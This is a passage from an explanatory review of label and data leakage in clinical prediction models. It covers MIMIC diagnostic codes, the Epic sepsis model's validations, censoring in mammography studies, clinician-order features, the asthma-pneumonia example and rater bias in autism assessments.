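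The experiment shows that hindsight codes are sufficient for an excellent score, but it doesn't measure how much of the score is due to hindsight. Measuring that would require a second model, built with the same patients and method but using only the diagnoses known at the time of prediction. Doctors may well recognise some of the strong predictors, such as a ruptured abdominal aneurysm, within hours of arrival, and a fair model could use those. MIMIC doesn't support this comparison because it has no history of changes to the codes and no time-stamped list of each patient's problems. Using only codes from earlier admissions would be a partial substitute. The published models with lower scores are weak evidence of the size of the effect, since they also differ from these models in ways other than their use of codes.

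Ramadan and colleagues also looked for the practice in published studies. They ranked papers using MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV by citations per year and went down the list until they had 100 studies that built a prediction model, 50 for each version of the database. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnostic codes from that admission as features. The documentation for both versions describes how the codes arise and warns against using them in this way.

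The 40% figure describes well-cited papers on one hospital's data. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that private datasets with worse documentation have the problem at least as often, but say they have no evidence for this. The figure also counts every study that used a leaky type of feature, regardless of how much the feature improved its results. A study that used codes only to mark long-standing diabetes would count the same as one that used the code for cardiac arrest, although the diabetes was probably known on arrival.

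### Why a "present on admission" flag doesn't help

American hospitals attach a flag to each diagnostic code to show whether the patient already had the condition on arrival. Keeping only the codes flagged as present on arrival would remove the cardiac arrest and the septic shock from the example above, but the flags are also assigned with hindsight. The instructions from the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services tell coders to assign them after assigning the codes.

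The flag also covers conditions that were present on admission but diagnosed later. The imaginary patient had appendicitis before arriving, so a coder would correctly flag it as present on admission, but no doctor had diagnosed it by Tuesday at 08:00. Using the flag would give the model the result of a scan that had not yet taken place.

Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend selecting data by when the electronic record stored them, rather than by other timestamps or assumptions about what staff must have known. They advise developers to fix the prediction time in advance, trace the source of each variable with help from clinicians and data specialists, and publish a short statement of when each kind of variable becomes available. Codes from earlier admissions are safer than current ones, but hospitals sometimes edit the earlier codes too during disputes with insurers. *Machine Learning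 on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review, similarly treats an explicit starting time, with a declared gap between the prediction and the outcome, as a consistent marker of a good study.

### Blood-pressure drugs and the prediction of hypertension

A model can follow the storage-time rule and still predict something doctors already know. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, used statewide health records from Maine to predict who would receive a new diagnosis of hypertension (high blood pressure). They trained XGBoost on 823,627 people, with features from 2013 and diagnoses from 2014, and tested it on 680,810 people, with features from 2014 and diagnoses from 2015. The AUROC was 0.917 in the training group and 0.870 in the test group. They reported that the model was already in use in Maine.

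Three years later, in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) pointed to a feature ranking in the study's supplementary material. Five of the six most important features were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all common drugs for high blood pressure. They argued that the model may have been picking out people who already had hypertension but had no recorded diagnosis. As in Kapoor and Narayanan's hypertension example, a prescription suggests that a doctor has already made the diagnosis.

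The features were timed correctly, because the prescriptions came from the year before the recorded diagnosis, but the label could date the disease too late. Ye and colleagues defined hypertension by its diagnostic code and excluded people who had received that code before the year of the outcome. If a doctor prescribed lisinopril for high blood pressure in 2013 but the code was first entered in 2014, the patient counted as a new case despite already having hypertension when the drug was prescribed.

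In partial defence of the model, doctors also prescribe these drugs for other conditions, such as heart failure, so a prescription does not prove that a patient has hypertension. But elsewhere in the paper, Ye and colleagues used psychiatric drugs as proxies for mental-health diagnoses, which were withheld from Maine's records. By the same reasoning, lisinopril would be a proxy for hypertension.

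Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues invited them to republish the AUROC after fixing the leak. The corresponding author did not respond to the journal's invitation to reply, so it's hard to say how much the drugs contributed to the score. Age clearly accounts for part of it, since 89% of the people in the lowest-risk group were under 35. Among people aged 65 and over, the AUROC was only 0.744, even with the drugs included.

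To show how large this effect can be, Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues used different data to predict which COVID-19 patients would go into intensive care. They made the predictions with and without a feature for mechanical ventilation, which usually begins only after a patient enters intensive care. Removing this feature lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and lowered precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, from 0.49 to 0.17.

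They also claim that no statistical method can detect leakage, and that researchers need to think through how each feature relates to the outcome over time. The first claim is too strong if it means statistics can't help, because a ranking of features raised their suspicion. But they had to know what lisinopril was for to see the problem in the ranking.

### Records that stop at different points

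The label can leak even when every value in the data is legitimate, because of how much of each patient's record the researcher kept. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) describes a common way to prepare data for predicting sepsis. For patients who develop sepsis, the researcher keeps the record from admission until the sepsis begins. For the other patients, who have no such cutoff, the researcher keeps the whole stay. The time since admission then helps reveal the label. So do events that usually happen shortly before discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, because they appear mostly in the records of patients without sepsis.

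A team at Duke University made a version of this mistake and found it before the model reached clinicians (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2023, *A case study on deep learning label leakage*). The team had trained a neural network to predict from routine records whether a child would develop sepsis within six hours. The training data covered 17,491 hospital encounters, 464 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.936 on the test set and 0.937 on 6,545 later encounters, so the model's performance seemed stable over time.

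They then ran a silent trial, in which the model processed live data for two months but sent its alarms only to the developers. Based on the earlier results, they expected about 2 alarms a day but got about 30. The model raised an alarm for almost every patient in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

The researchers traced the alarms to the lengths of the records. In the training data, they had cut each septic child's record at the moment when the child met the definition of sepsis. This reduced the average septic record from 459.6 hours to 39.6 hours, while the average record without sepsis lasted 77.3 hours. Because the network needed inputs of equal length, they had padded short records with zeros to 168 hours. A later step in the network, which rescaled its internal values, gave records with more zeros a lower average. This average gave the network information about a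 record's length, and it learned to associate short records with sepsis. On the live system, it therefore raised alarms for children who had just arrived, because their records were also short.

Testing on later patients could not expose this problem because the developers had cut those patients' records in the same way and fed each one to the model all at once. The problem appeared in the silent trial because data arrived gradually, as they would in use.

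Tang and colleagues retrained the network without the rescaling step, and the AUROC fell to 0.782. A second score, which depends heavily on how many alarms are false, fell from 0.440 to 0.01. They conclude that leakage had inflated the original results. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because removing the rescaling step may also have made the network harder to train. The retrained model still received records of unequal length, so some leakage may remain. A cleaner remedy would be to make predictions for all the children at the same points in their stay, such as six hours after arrival, using only the data stored by then.

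### Models that learn how long a patient was followed

A related leak affects models that predict events years ahead. Researchers often collect patient records over a long period but stop recording outcomes for everyone on the same date, so recent patients have had less time in which an event could be recorded. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can use this difference if its features reveal the date of the record.

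Let D be the date of a patient's record and τ the date on which the study stops collecting outcomes. The longest possible follow-up is

A = τ − D

To score a model's five-year predictions, researchers compare patients who had the event within five years with patients known to have gone more than five years without it. Suppose a breast cancer study ends in August 2020, and two women in it each had a mammogram in August 2018. One is diagnosed with cancer in 2019, so she counts as a case. The other remains healthy, but researchers can't confirm five cancer-free years until 2023, so they leave her out. As a result, every 2018 mammogram in the comparison belongs to a woman with cancer. A model can score well by assigning high risk to recent images, even if it has learned nothing about cancer.

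Xu and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 records from 2018 to 2025 and a cut-off in 2026. Every record had the same underlying risk, so a model that predicted only risk could not exceed an AUROC of 0.5. Of the 128 features, 32 carried information about the date and the rest were noise. When the date was easy to infer from the features, a neural network that estimated risk over separate time intervals reached a five-year AUROC of 0.733. Its C-index stayed at about 0.5, so these two common metrics gave conflicting results in this setting.

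In a more realistic version, the researchers could record an event whenever it occurred but could confirm that a person was healthy only up to their last visit. This shortened the known follow-up of recent healthy patients even further. The AUROC rose to 0.806 and the C-index to 0.606, although there was again nothing real to predict.

They then tested the idea on 25,511 screening mammograms from 8,702 women, taken between January 2013 and August 2020. One version of the dataset used outcomes up to August 2020. The other used the same images but followed the women until August 2025, so every image had at least five years of possible follow-up. They trained one network on each version, with the same design and settings. A separate network could estimate the year of an image from the image alone, with an AUROC of 0.83.

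| Years ahead | Exam date alone, short follow-up | Model, short follow-up | Exam date alone, long follow-up | Model, long follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

With short follow-up, the model's AUROC rose as the prediction horizon lengthened, which would be surprising for a real forecast. The exam date, which contains nothing about the individual woman, had a higher AUROC than the model at every horizon. With long follow-up, the date was almost useless, and the model's AUROC was 0.68 at every horizon.

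To check whether the model was using the date, Xu and colleagues paired exams with the same outcome and similar follow-up, then counted how often the later exam received the higher risk. A model that ignores dates should do this about half the time. Their model did so 56% to 58% of the time with short follow-up and 49% with long follow-up. The preference for recent images with short follow-up was fairly small, although the AUROC at five years was 0.18 higher. Because the longer follow-up changed the labels used for both training and scoring, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from what the model learned and how much from how it was scored.

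The mammography networks worked from images, but expert-chosen features can also reveal when a record was made. American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnostic codes on 1 October 2015, so the format of a code alone can show whether a record comes from before or after the switch. New drugs and laboratory tests date a record in a similar way.

Removing every trace of the date is difficult, and some traces may be hard to separate from real signs of disease. Xu and colleagues recommend changing the cohort instead, so that when a model predicts n years ahead, patients have at least n years of possible follow-up after the latest record. Researchers who can't wait can drop the recent patients. In the simple simulation, either remedy returned the AUROC to 0.5. In the more realistic one, longer follow-up reduced it to 0.513, but dropping recent patients reduced it only to 0.630, because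 the remaining healthy patients still differed in how long their health was documented. A standard correction that weights patients by their chance of dropping out had little effect, since it cannot supply healthy recent patients missing from the data.

### When "no time machine" is too simple

The common advice on leakage is that a model may use only what is known at prediction time. Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich set out this "no time machine" requirement in a 2011 paper on leakage in data mining, which Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues cite. The requirement excludes the diagnostic codes that hospitals finalise after discharge. But the hypertension model met it, and so did the mammography networks, because a mammogram already exists when the model processes it.

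Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, argue that this rule is too simple a way to avoid leakage. They propose judging features by the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions, and say that some leakage is appropriate in practice.

Whether a feature is a leak can depend on how often a model makes its predictions. The blood result that reached the database at 09:10 on Tuesday would be a leak in a model that runs once, on admission. The Duke model ran every 15 minutes, and a model like that could legitimately use the result from its next run onwards. Each run has its own prediction time, so a developer has to rebuild the record as it stood at each one.

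Perspective refers to when the model is applied to a patient's record. A model that estimates how many of a hospital's patients had sepsis last year is applied to completed stays, so it can use the final diagnostic codes, even though they contain a good deal of information about the answer. The same codes would be unacceptable in a model that warns nurses about patients who are still on the ward.

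Applicability is about which patients and decisions a prediction is for. Lasko and colleagues point out that a patient may have a fever and a fast heartbeat for some time before the record formally shows sepsis. These signs are available when the model makes its prediction, but a warning based on them is less useful if the sepsis is already obvious to the doctors. Similarly, suppose a hospital stores a palliative-care order on Tuesday and runs a model on Wednesday. The order is a legitimate and informative feature if the hospital uses the model to plan how many beds it will need, but if it uses the model to decide which patients to approach about palliative care, the order only identifies patients whom someone has already approached.

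## Features that record what clinicians suspected or did

Many entries in a hospital record, including the palliative-care order and test orders, exist because a clinician decided something. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient who arrives at the emergency department with chest pain. The doctor suspects a heart attack and orders a test for troponin, a heart-muscle protein. The order enters the record before the result does. A model trained on many such patients has learned that people with a troponin order have more heart attacks than people without one, so it raises its estimate of this patient's risk. The higher estimate reflects the doctor's suspicion, because the model has no information yet about the patient's heart.

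A check of timestamps would pass this feature, because the hospital stored the order before the prediction time. Some invented numbers show what such a feature can and can't do. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 patients in a hospital will develop sepsis. The doctors suspect 100 patients, including 40 of those 50, and order a blood culture for each of the 100. A model that knows only whether a patient has a culture order will learn to give those 100 patients a risk of 40% and the other 900 a risk of 1.1% (10 in 900). For a yes-or-no feature, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity:

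AUROC = (40/50 + 890/950) / 2 = (0.80 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.87

Before the doctors place any orders, the model gives all 1,000 patients the same predicted risk, so its AUROC is 0.5. Afterwards its AUROC is 0.87, but it gives the ten patients whose sepsis nobody suspected a falsely low risk, well below the hospital average of 5%.

### When the hour of a test predicts more than its result

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured how much information test orders carry. The study used the records of 669,452 patients who visited two large Boston hospitals within one year, and covered 272 kinds of laboratory test. The outcome was whether the record showed the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

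They first looked only at whether a patient had received each test, not at the results. After they adjusted for age, sex and race, 233 of the 272 tests (86%) were significantly associated with survival. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The other 22 were associated with better survival, and included cholesterol tests and others that doctors at these hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

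Next, they compared two sets of features for each test. One set covered the patient's body: the test result and any flag marking it as high or low. The other covered the process of care: the hour and day of the order and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, at least one set improved on a survival prediction made from age, sex and race alone. For 118 of these (68%), the process features predicted survival better than the result did.

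Doctors seldom test white blood cell counts in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient, so the time of a test can help predict survival. Among patients tested at 4 am, 85.4% of those with a normal count were alive three years later. Among patients tested at 4 pm, the figure was 93.0% for an abnormally low count and 91.4% for a high one. Survival differed even more with the time since the last test. The survival rate was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after their last test, compared with 97.4% for patients with a low count at least a year after theirs.

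Timing may not outrank physiology in a full clinical model, because Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one kind of test at a time. A single white-cell count is a narrow measurement, whereas the decision to order it at 4 am reflects everything the doctor saw. Combining both sets of features gave the best prediction for 127 (60%) of the 210 tests with enough repeat measurements to model. The effect of the hour may also be partly biological, since certain blood values rise and fall over the day.

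Researchers can also mistake the effects of clinicians' testing decisions for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily rhythms, describes how researchers attributed a 24-hour pattern in critically ill patients' glucose levels to the body clock. Later work found that at least part of the pattern arose because hospitals tested sicker patients more often.

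Developers can give a model information about what clinicians suspected or did without using clinical orders as features. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in a high-risk class had about five times as many days with laboratory results as patients in the healthiest class, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. A count of creatinine tests, or a column that marks a value as "not measured", therefore partly reflects how worried the doctors were.

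### Predicting outcomes from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues asked how well a model could perform using almost only data on clinicians' actions. They distinguish "clinician-initiated" data, such as a non-routine test order, a prescription or a referral, from data that directly reflect the patient's body, such as a test result. Hospital charges are mainly clinician-initiated. For example, a bill lists two troponin tests and aspirin, but not the test results.

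Their data covered 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018, but included no laboratory values, vital signs or notes. The model received each patient's demographics, some facts about the admission (such as whether it was an emergency) and all charges up to midnight on the first day. A patient who arrived at 11:30 pm contributed only half an hour of charges. They compared their model with the best published results of a model that used full electronic records, including notes and laboratory results.

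| Outcome | AUROC from charges | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The charges model's improvement over chance (a score of 0.5) was between 78% and 89% of the benchmark's. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with scores similar to the charges model's may rely on information from clinicians' behaviour, and that a model meant to guide individual decisions should have to score higher.

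The comparison shows that a model can score well using clinicians' actions, but not that the full-record model depends on them. The two models used different patients, and the charges model had about 200 times as many admissions to learn from. Charges also reveal some physiology, since a bill for a ventilator indicates that a patient could not breathe unaided, whatever the doctor suspected.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence about what the charges mean. The researchers trained one model on all patients and another only on patients with heart attacks, then tested both on heart-attack admissions from 2018. The specialised model did better despite training on far fewer cases. They attribute this to the same action meaning different things in different settings. When every patient has the same diagnosis and a standard course of treatment, a departure from that course gives the model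 information about the patient.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis alerts are a practical test because they are meant to warn clinicians before they act. The hospital records software company Epic Systems released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression that updates a patient's score, from 0 to 100, several times an hour. Its features include antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection.

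The label had a similar weakness. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. Under that definition, a score that rises because of clinicians' first orders can count as an early warning.

Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, using a definition of sepsis based on clinical criteria (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). When they counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Of the 843 septic patients it did identify, 660 had received timely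 antibiotics anyway. An alert might have made a difference for the remaining 183, or about 1 in 38 of the patients with alerts.

This validation included predictions made until a patient met the definition of sepsis, but clinicians often act before then. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore moved the cut-off back to the first order suggesting that a clinician had recognised possible sepsis. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at the same institution, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The orders they counted were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of the septic stays, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

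| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids) | 0.55 |
| Before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before the first diagnostic order (lactate or culture) | 0.49 |
| Before any of the four | 0.47 |

Under the strictest restriction, the model did no better than chance. At the hospital's alert threshold, it identified 20% of the septic patients, and 5% of its alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. When the evaluation included all scores until discharge, the model identified 79% of the septic patients at the same threshold, and 16% of its alerts were correct.

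The drop in AUROC from 0.87 to 0.47 probably reflects the number of scores each patient had as well as clinicians' orders. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off, and a longer series of scores is more likely to include a high one. Septic patients stayed in hospital for a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 hours for the others, which favours the model when all scores count. But they typically met the sepsis criteria after only 5 hours, so the earlier cut-offs leave them with very few scores. This may be why the AUROC fell slightly below 0.5. Early scores are also based on less data. Septic patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria.

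Kamran and colleagues tried to separate these effects by building a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders. Moving the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order lowered the comparison model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.51 and the Epic model's from 0.62 to 0.47. Both models lost the same hours of data, so most of the Epic model's loss of 0.15 may come from predicting earlier. Its additional loss of 0.06 roughly indicates how much it relied on clinicians' actions.

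Either cause can make the alert arrive too late to give the doctor new information. Other studies found similar delays. In a comparison of Epic's model with older bedside scores, reported by TechTarget, clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the model's score crossed its stricter alert thresholds. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert four hours before the formal onset could therefore still come three hours after an attentive doctor would have started treatment.

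Epic disputes that the model is of little use. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied it in clinical settings with different workflows and had published findings that it improved patients' outcomes. An AUROC doesn't measure that effect. An alert may improve care by prompting a nurse or pharmacist to follow up on a suspicion that a doctor has recorded but not fully acted on.

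### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using logistic regression, and each hospital system can adjust it with its own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list the first version's use of antibiotics as a feature among the likely reasons for its poor results, and say that the revision addressed the earlier concerns about method. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

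Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four American health systems, 7,401 of them with sepsis. They used live scores collected after each system had introduced the new version. Like Kamran and colleagues, they measured performance before the formal onset of sepsis and then before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

| New version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
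|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the Sepsis-3 criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead over the first order (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Moving the cut-off to the first order lowered the new version's AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03, so this version seems to depend much less on clinicians' orders than the first did. It also did better in the same patients. The first version's AUROC before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems.

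These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.47 from the earlier study. The new study used a different definition of sepsis and included people who visited only the emergency department, many of whom went home within hours and were probably easy to rank as low-risk. The lead times cover only the septic patients the model identified, at a threshold set to catch 60% of all septic patients. At that threshold, 13% to 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, depending on the system.

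The label still depends on what clinicians did, which is a more basic limitation. Sepsis-3 requires suspected infection, which Wong and colleagues identified by a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated therefore counts as not having sepsis, and an alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. The study can show that the model often flags sepsis before doctors do, but not that it finds cases they would have missed.

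The alerts may also have influenced the labels. The new version was sending live alerts during the study, and a doctor who responded by ordering a culture and antibiotics would have supplied part of the evidence that the patient had sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but note that sepsis rates stayed close to their past levels and that the four systems had already been using alerts from the old version. That makes a large effect less likely, though the alerts could have changed which patients received the label without changing the overall rate.

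In the first hour of a visit, the model's scores are also unreliable unless clinicians have done a blood count, so the researchers discarded scores made without one. They excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count, because those patients had no usable score. These cases made up 10% to 30% of septic visits, depending on the system.

### How asthma came to look protective

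A clinician's action can also mislead a model by changing the outcome, even when the action isn't among the features. The best-known case is described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In a 1990s project, researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which learned readable if-then rules from the same data, produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

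Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. When the researchers looked into the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death, they found that hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma directly to intensive care, which had reduced their death rate to below the average. The rule was therefore correct for predicting deaths under existing care, but using it to decide who could safely go home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that kept them alive.

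The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, but they could not read the network to check this or to look for similar patterns. They decided it was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a generalized additive model to the same data, from about 14,000 patients, and allowed some pairs of features to interact. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 versus 0.843), and its terms were still readable. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. An expert can correct this by setting asthma's contribution to zero or making it positive, without changing the other terms.

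The edit stops the model from treating asthma as a reason to send someone home. If nearly all patients with asthma received intensive care, the data contain little information about what happens to them without it, so the correct risk has to come from medical knowledge. The edited model would probably score slightly worse on an ordinary test set, because the test patients with asthma also received intensive care and mostly survived. Caruana and colleagues did not try the edited model on patients.

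Deleting asthma from the feature list and retraining would be less reliable than keeping it during training and editing its term afterwards. Other features, such as wheezing, partly identify the same patients, so a model trained without asthma could transfer some of the false benefit to those features. Keeping asthma in during training reduces this transfer.

A readable model makes such an error visible, but a reviewer still has to recognize the pattern as implausible. Suppose that, without intensive care, asthma doubles the risk of death from 10% to 20%. If intensive care lowers the risk for patients with asthma to 8%, asthma looks protective and a doctor will object. If it lowers their risk only to 12%, asthma looks slightly harmful. Doctors expect that, so a reviewer would probably accept the pattern, although it understates the risk without intensive care by 8 percentage points. For many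 features, such as a moderately low sodium level, a reviewer may have no firm expectation to compare with the model's curve.

### Who can use such a prediction

Researchers disagree about whether to remove or use information that comes from clinicians' behaviour. Agniel and colleagues object to treating it as noise. They point out that a test order at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience and examination of the patient, which the record may not otherwise contain. They suggest that insurers could use this information to forecast costs. Researchers whose data lack test results could also guess which results were abnormal from how soon the doctor repeated the test.

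Some developers openly use doctors' test orders as features. *Predicting Adverse Outcomes for Febrile Patients in the Emergency Department* describes a model whose features record which of a set of expert-chosen laboratory tests doctors have ordered, so that it can estimate a patient's risk before the results arrive. The model predicts death or admission to intensive care. Doctors also decide whom to admit, so the model partly predicts one clinical decision from another.

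Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues accept that predictions based on doctors' orders could help administrators plan beds and staff. A manager responsible for 300 patients can't ask every doctor how worried they are, but a model can infer this from their orders. The doctor who placed the order already knows, and the model may even mislead them. If a test for a dangerous condition comes back normal, the doctor can rule the condition out, but a model that relies on the order may continue to show a high risk. The doctor may then order more tests to find out why.

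A second reader, a person or system that checks a doctor's judgement, needs information that doesn't come from that judgement. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose comparing a model that infers the doctor's opinion from the actions that follow a chest scan with one that reads the scan itself. If the first implies a low risk and the second a high one, either the doctor or the image model may be wrong, and someone should look again. The comparison would be much less useful if the image model also had access to the doctor's orders.

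Even a legitimate use can fail when practice changes. Suppose the invented hospital from the start of this section adopts a policy requiring a blood culture for every patient with a fever. It now orders 500 cultures, which include all 50 patients who will develop sepsis. The patients are no different, but the AUROC falls from 0.87 to 0.76. The old model still assigns a 40% risk to everyone with an order, although only 10% of them will develop sepsis. An administrator relying on the model would expect about 210 cases when there will be 50. The fall in AUROC understates the problem for the administrator, because planning depends on the number of cases as well as on the ranking of patients.

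Kamran and colleagues note that an American quality measure encourages hospitals to treat sepsis early, which could lead clinicians to place orders earlier in the illness. Agniel and colleagues warn that a survival model built from their data might be useful only at the two Boston hospitals and would need updating over time. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that differences in doctors' behaviour may explain why models often need retraining at each new institution. Neither of the last two studies tested this by moving a model to another hospital.

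## Expert ratings and named concepts that carry the diagnosis

A clinician's suspicion can also reach a model through scores that depend on judgment, such as ratings of whether a child's eye contact is unusual or whether a heart looks enlarged on an X-ray. A laboratory measures the same creatinine level whatever the doctor believes, but a rater who knows the diagnosis may let it influence the score. Something similar can happen when a neural network or a language model does the scoring.

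### Raters who know the diagnosis

Research on diagnostic tests calls this problem review bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, a review of research on how police officers assess people for drug use, describes two forms. Test review bias occurs when someone interprets the test while knowing the true diagnosis. Diagnostic review bias, mentioned earlier with incorporation bias, occurs when someone makes the diagnosis while knowing the test result. In a prediction dataset, a rater who knows the label while scoring a feature causes test review bias. Both biases make the features and the label agree more closely than they should.

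Suppose a rater watches recordings of 100 children with autism and 100 without, and marks whether each child's eye contact is unusual. It is clearly unusual in 45 of the children with autism and 25 of the others, and ambiguous in another 30 in each group. A rater who doesn't know the diagnoses and marks half of the ambiguous cases in each group as unusual will mark 60 children with autism and 40 without, which gives the feature an AUROC of 0.60. A rater who knows the diagnoses and marks ambiguous cases as unusual only when the child has autism will mark 75 and 25, which raises the AUROC to 0.75 even though the recordings are the same.

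A model trained on the second set of ratings learns that a child with the sign has a 75% chance of autism. When a clinic uses the model, nobody knows the diagnosis yet, and in a similar group of children, a child rated as having the sign has a 60% chance of autism. A held-out test set won't reveal the error if the same rater scored it knowing the diagnoses.

A rater can benefit from knowing only part of the answer. In one of the police studies, researchers told the officers that every subject would have taken a drug, and told them which categories were possible. The officers could therefore rule out LSD, alcohol and low blood sugar before examining anyone.

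The remedy is to blind the raters by keeping the diagnosis from them until their scores are final. In an example from *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, two radiologists looked for bladder tumours on CT scans without knowing what a camera examination of the same patients had found. Blinding matters most when a score depends on judgement, but researchers often fail to report it. In *Methodological Deficits in Diagnostic Research Using '-Omics' Technologies*, which covers tests such as gene-expression profiles, only 20 of 45 studies reported whether the people interpreting the test knew the diagnosis.

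Blinding can also withhold too much information. One of those studies hid the patient's sex and the tumour's appearance from the people interpreting a test, although a clinician using the test would know both. Ideally, raters have exactly the information that will be available in practice.

### The dispute over shorter autism assessments

Blinding can't remove an opinion the rater forms while observing the patient. This is one of the issues in a dispute over whether machine learning can shorten autism assessments. Clinicians often use two instruments. In the Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised (ADI-R), a trained professional asks a parent or carer 93 questions, which can take two and a half hours. In the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), an examiner spends 30 to 45 minutes playing and interacting with the child and scores what they see. Each instrument has an algorithm that adds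 up selected scores and compares the totals with cut-offs.

Wall, Dally and colleagues (2012), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Shorten the Behavioral Diagnosis of Autism*, looked for a shorter version of the ADI-R, partly because families may wait up to 13 months between a first screening and a diagnosis. They trained 15 kinds of classifier on the interviews of 891 people with autism and 75 who did not meet the criteria. The best used 7 of the 93 items. It identified everyone with autism and misclassified one of the 75 controls, an accuracy of 99.9%.

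The label came from the ADI-R, so the classifier was partly relearning a scoring rule from that rule's inputs. The two groups were also easy to separate. Another classifier, using only one item, correctly identified 99.6% of the people with autism and about 91% of the controls.

Wall and colleagues then tested the seven items on two other collections. The classifier correctly classified all but one of 1,976 people with autism, but only 9 of 17 controls. They pointed out that the ADOS had placed all eight misclassified controls on the autism spectrum. Because they had so few controls, they also simulated 1,000 by drawing answers at random from 92 real controls, and the classifier got 999 right. This was a weak test because most of the 92 came from the training data. The classifier misclassified 62 of another 1,000 simulated controls, whose scores fell just short of the cut-offs.

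In a companion study on the ADOS, Wall and colleagues reported that 8 of the 29 scores in one module were enough. Its training data included 612 children with autism but only 11 without.

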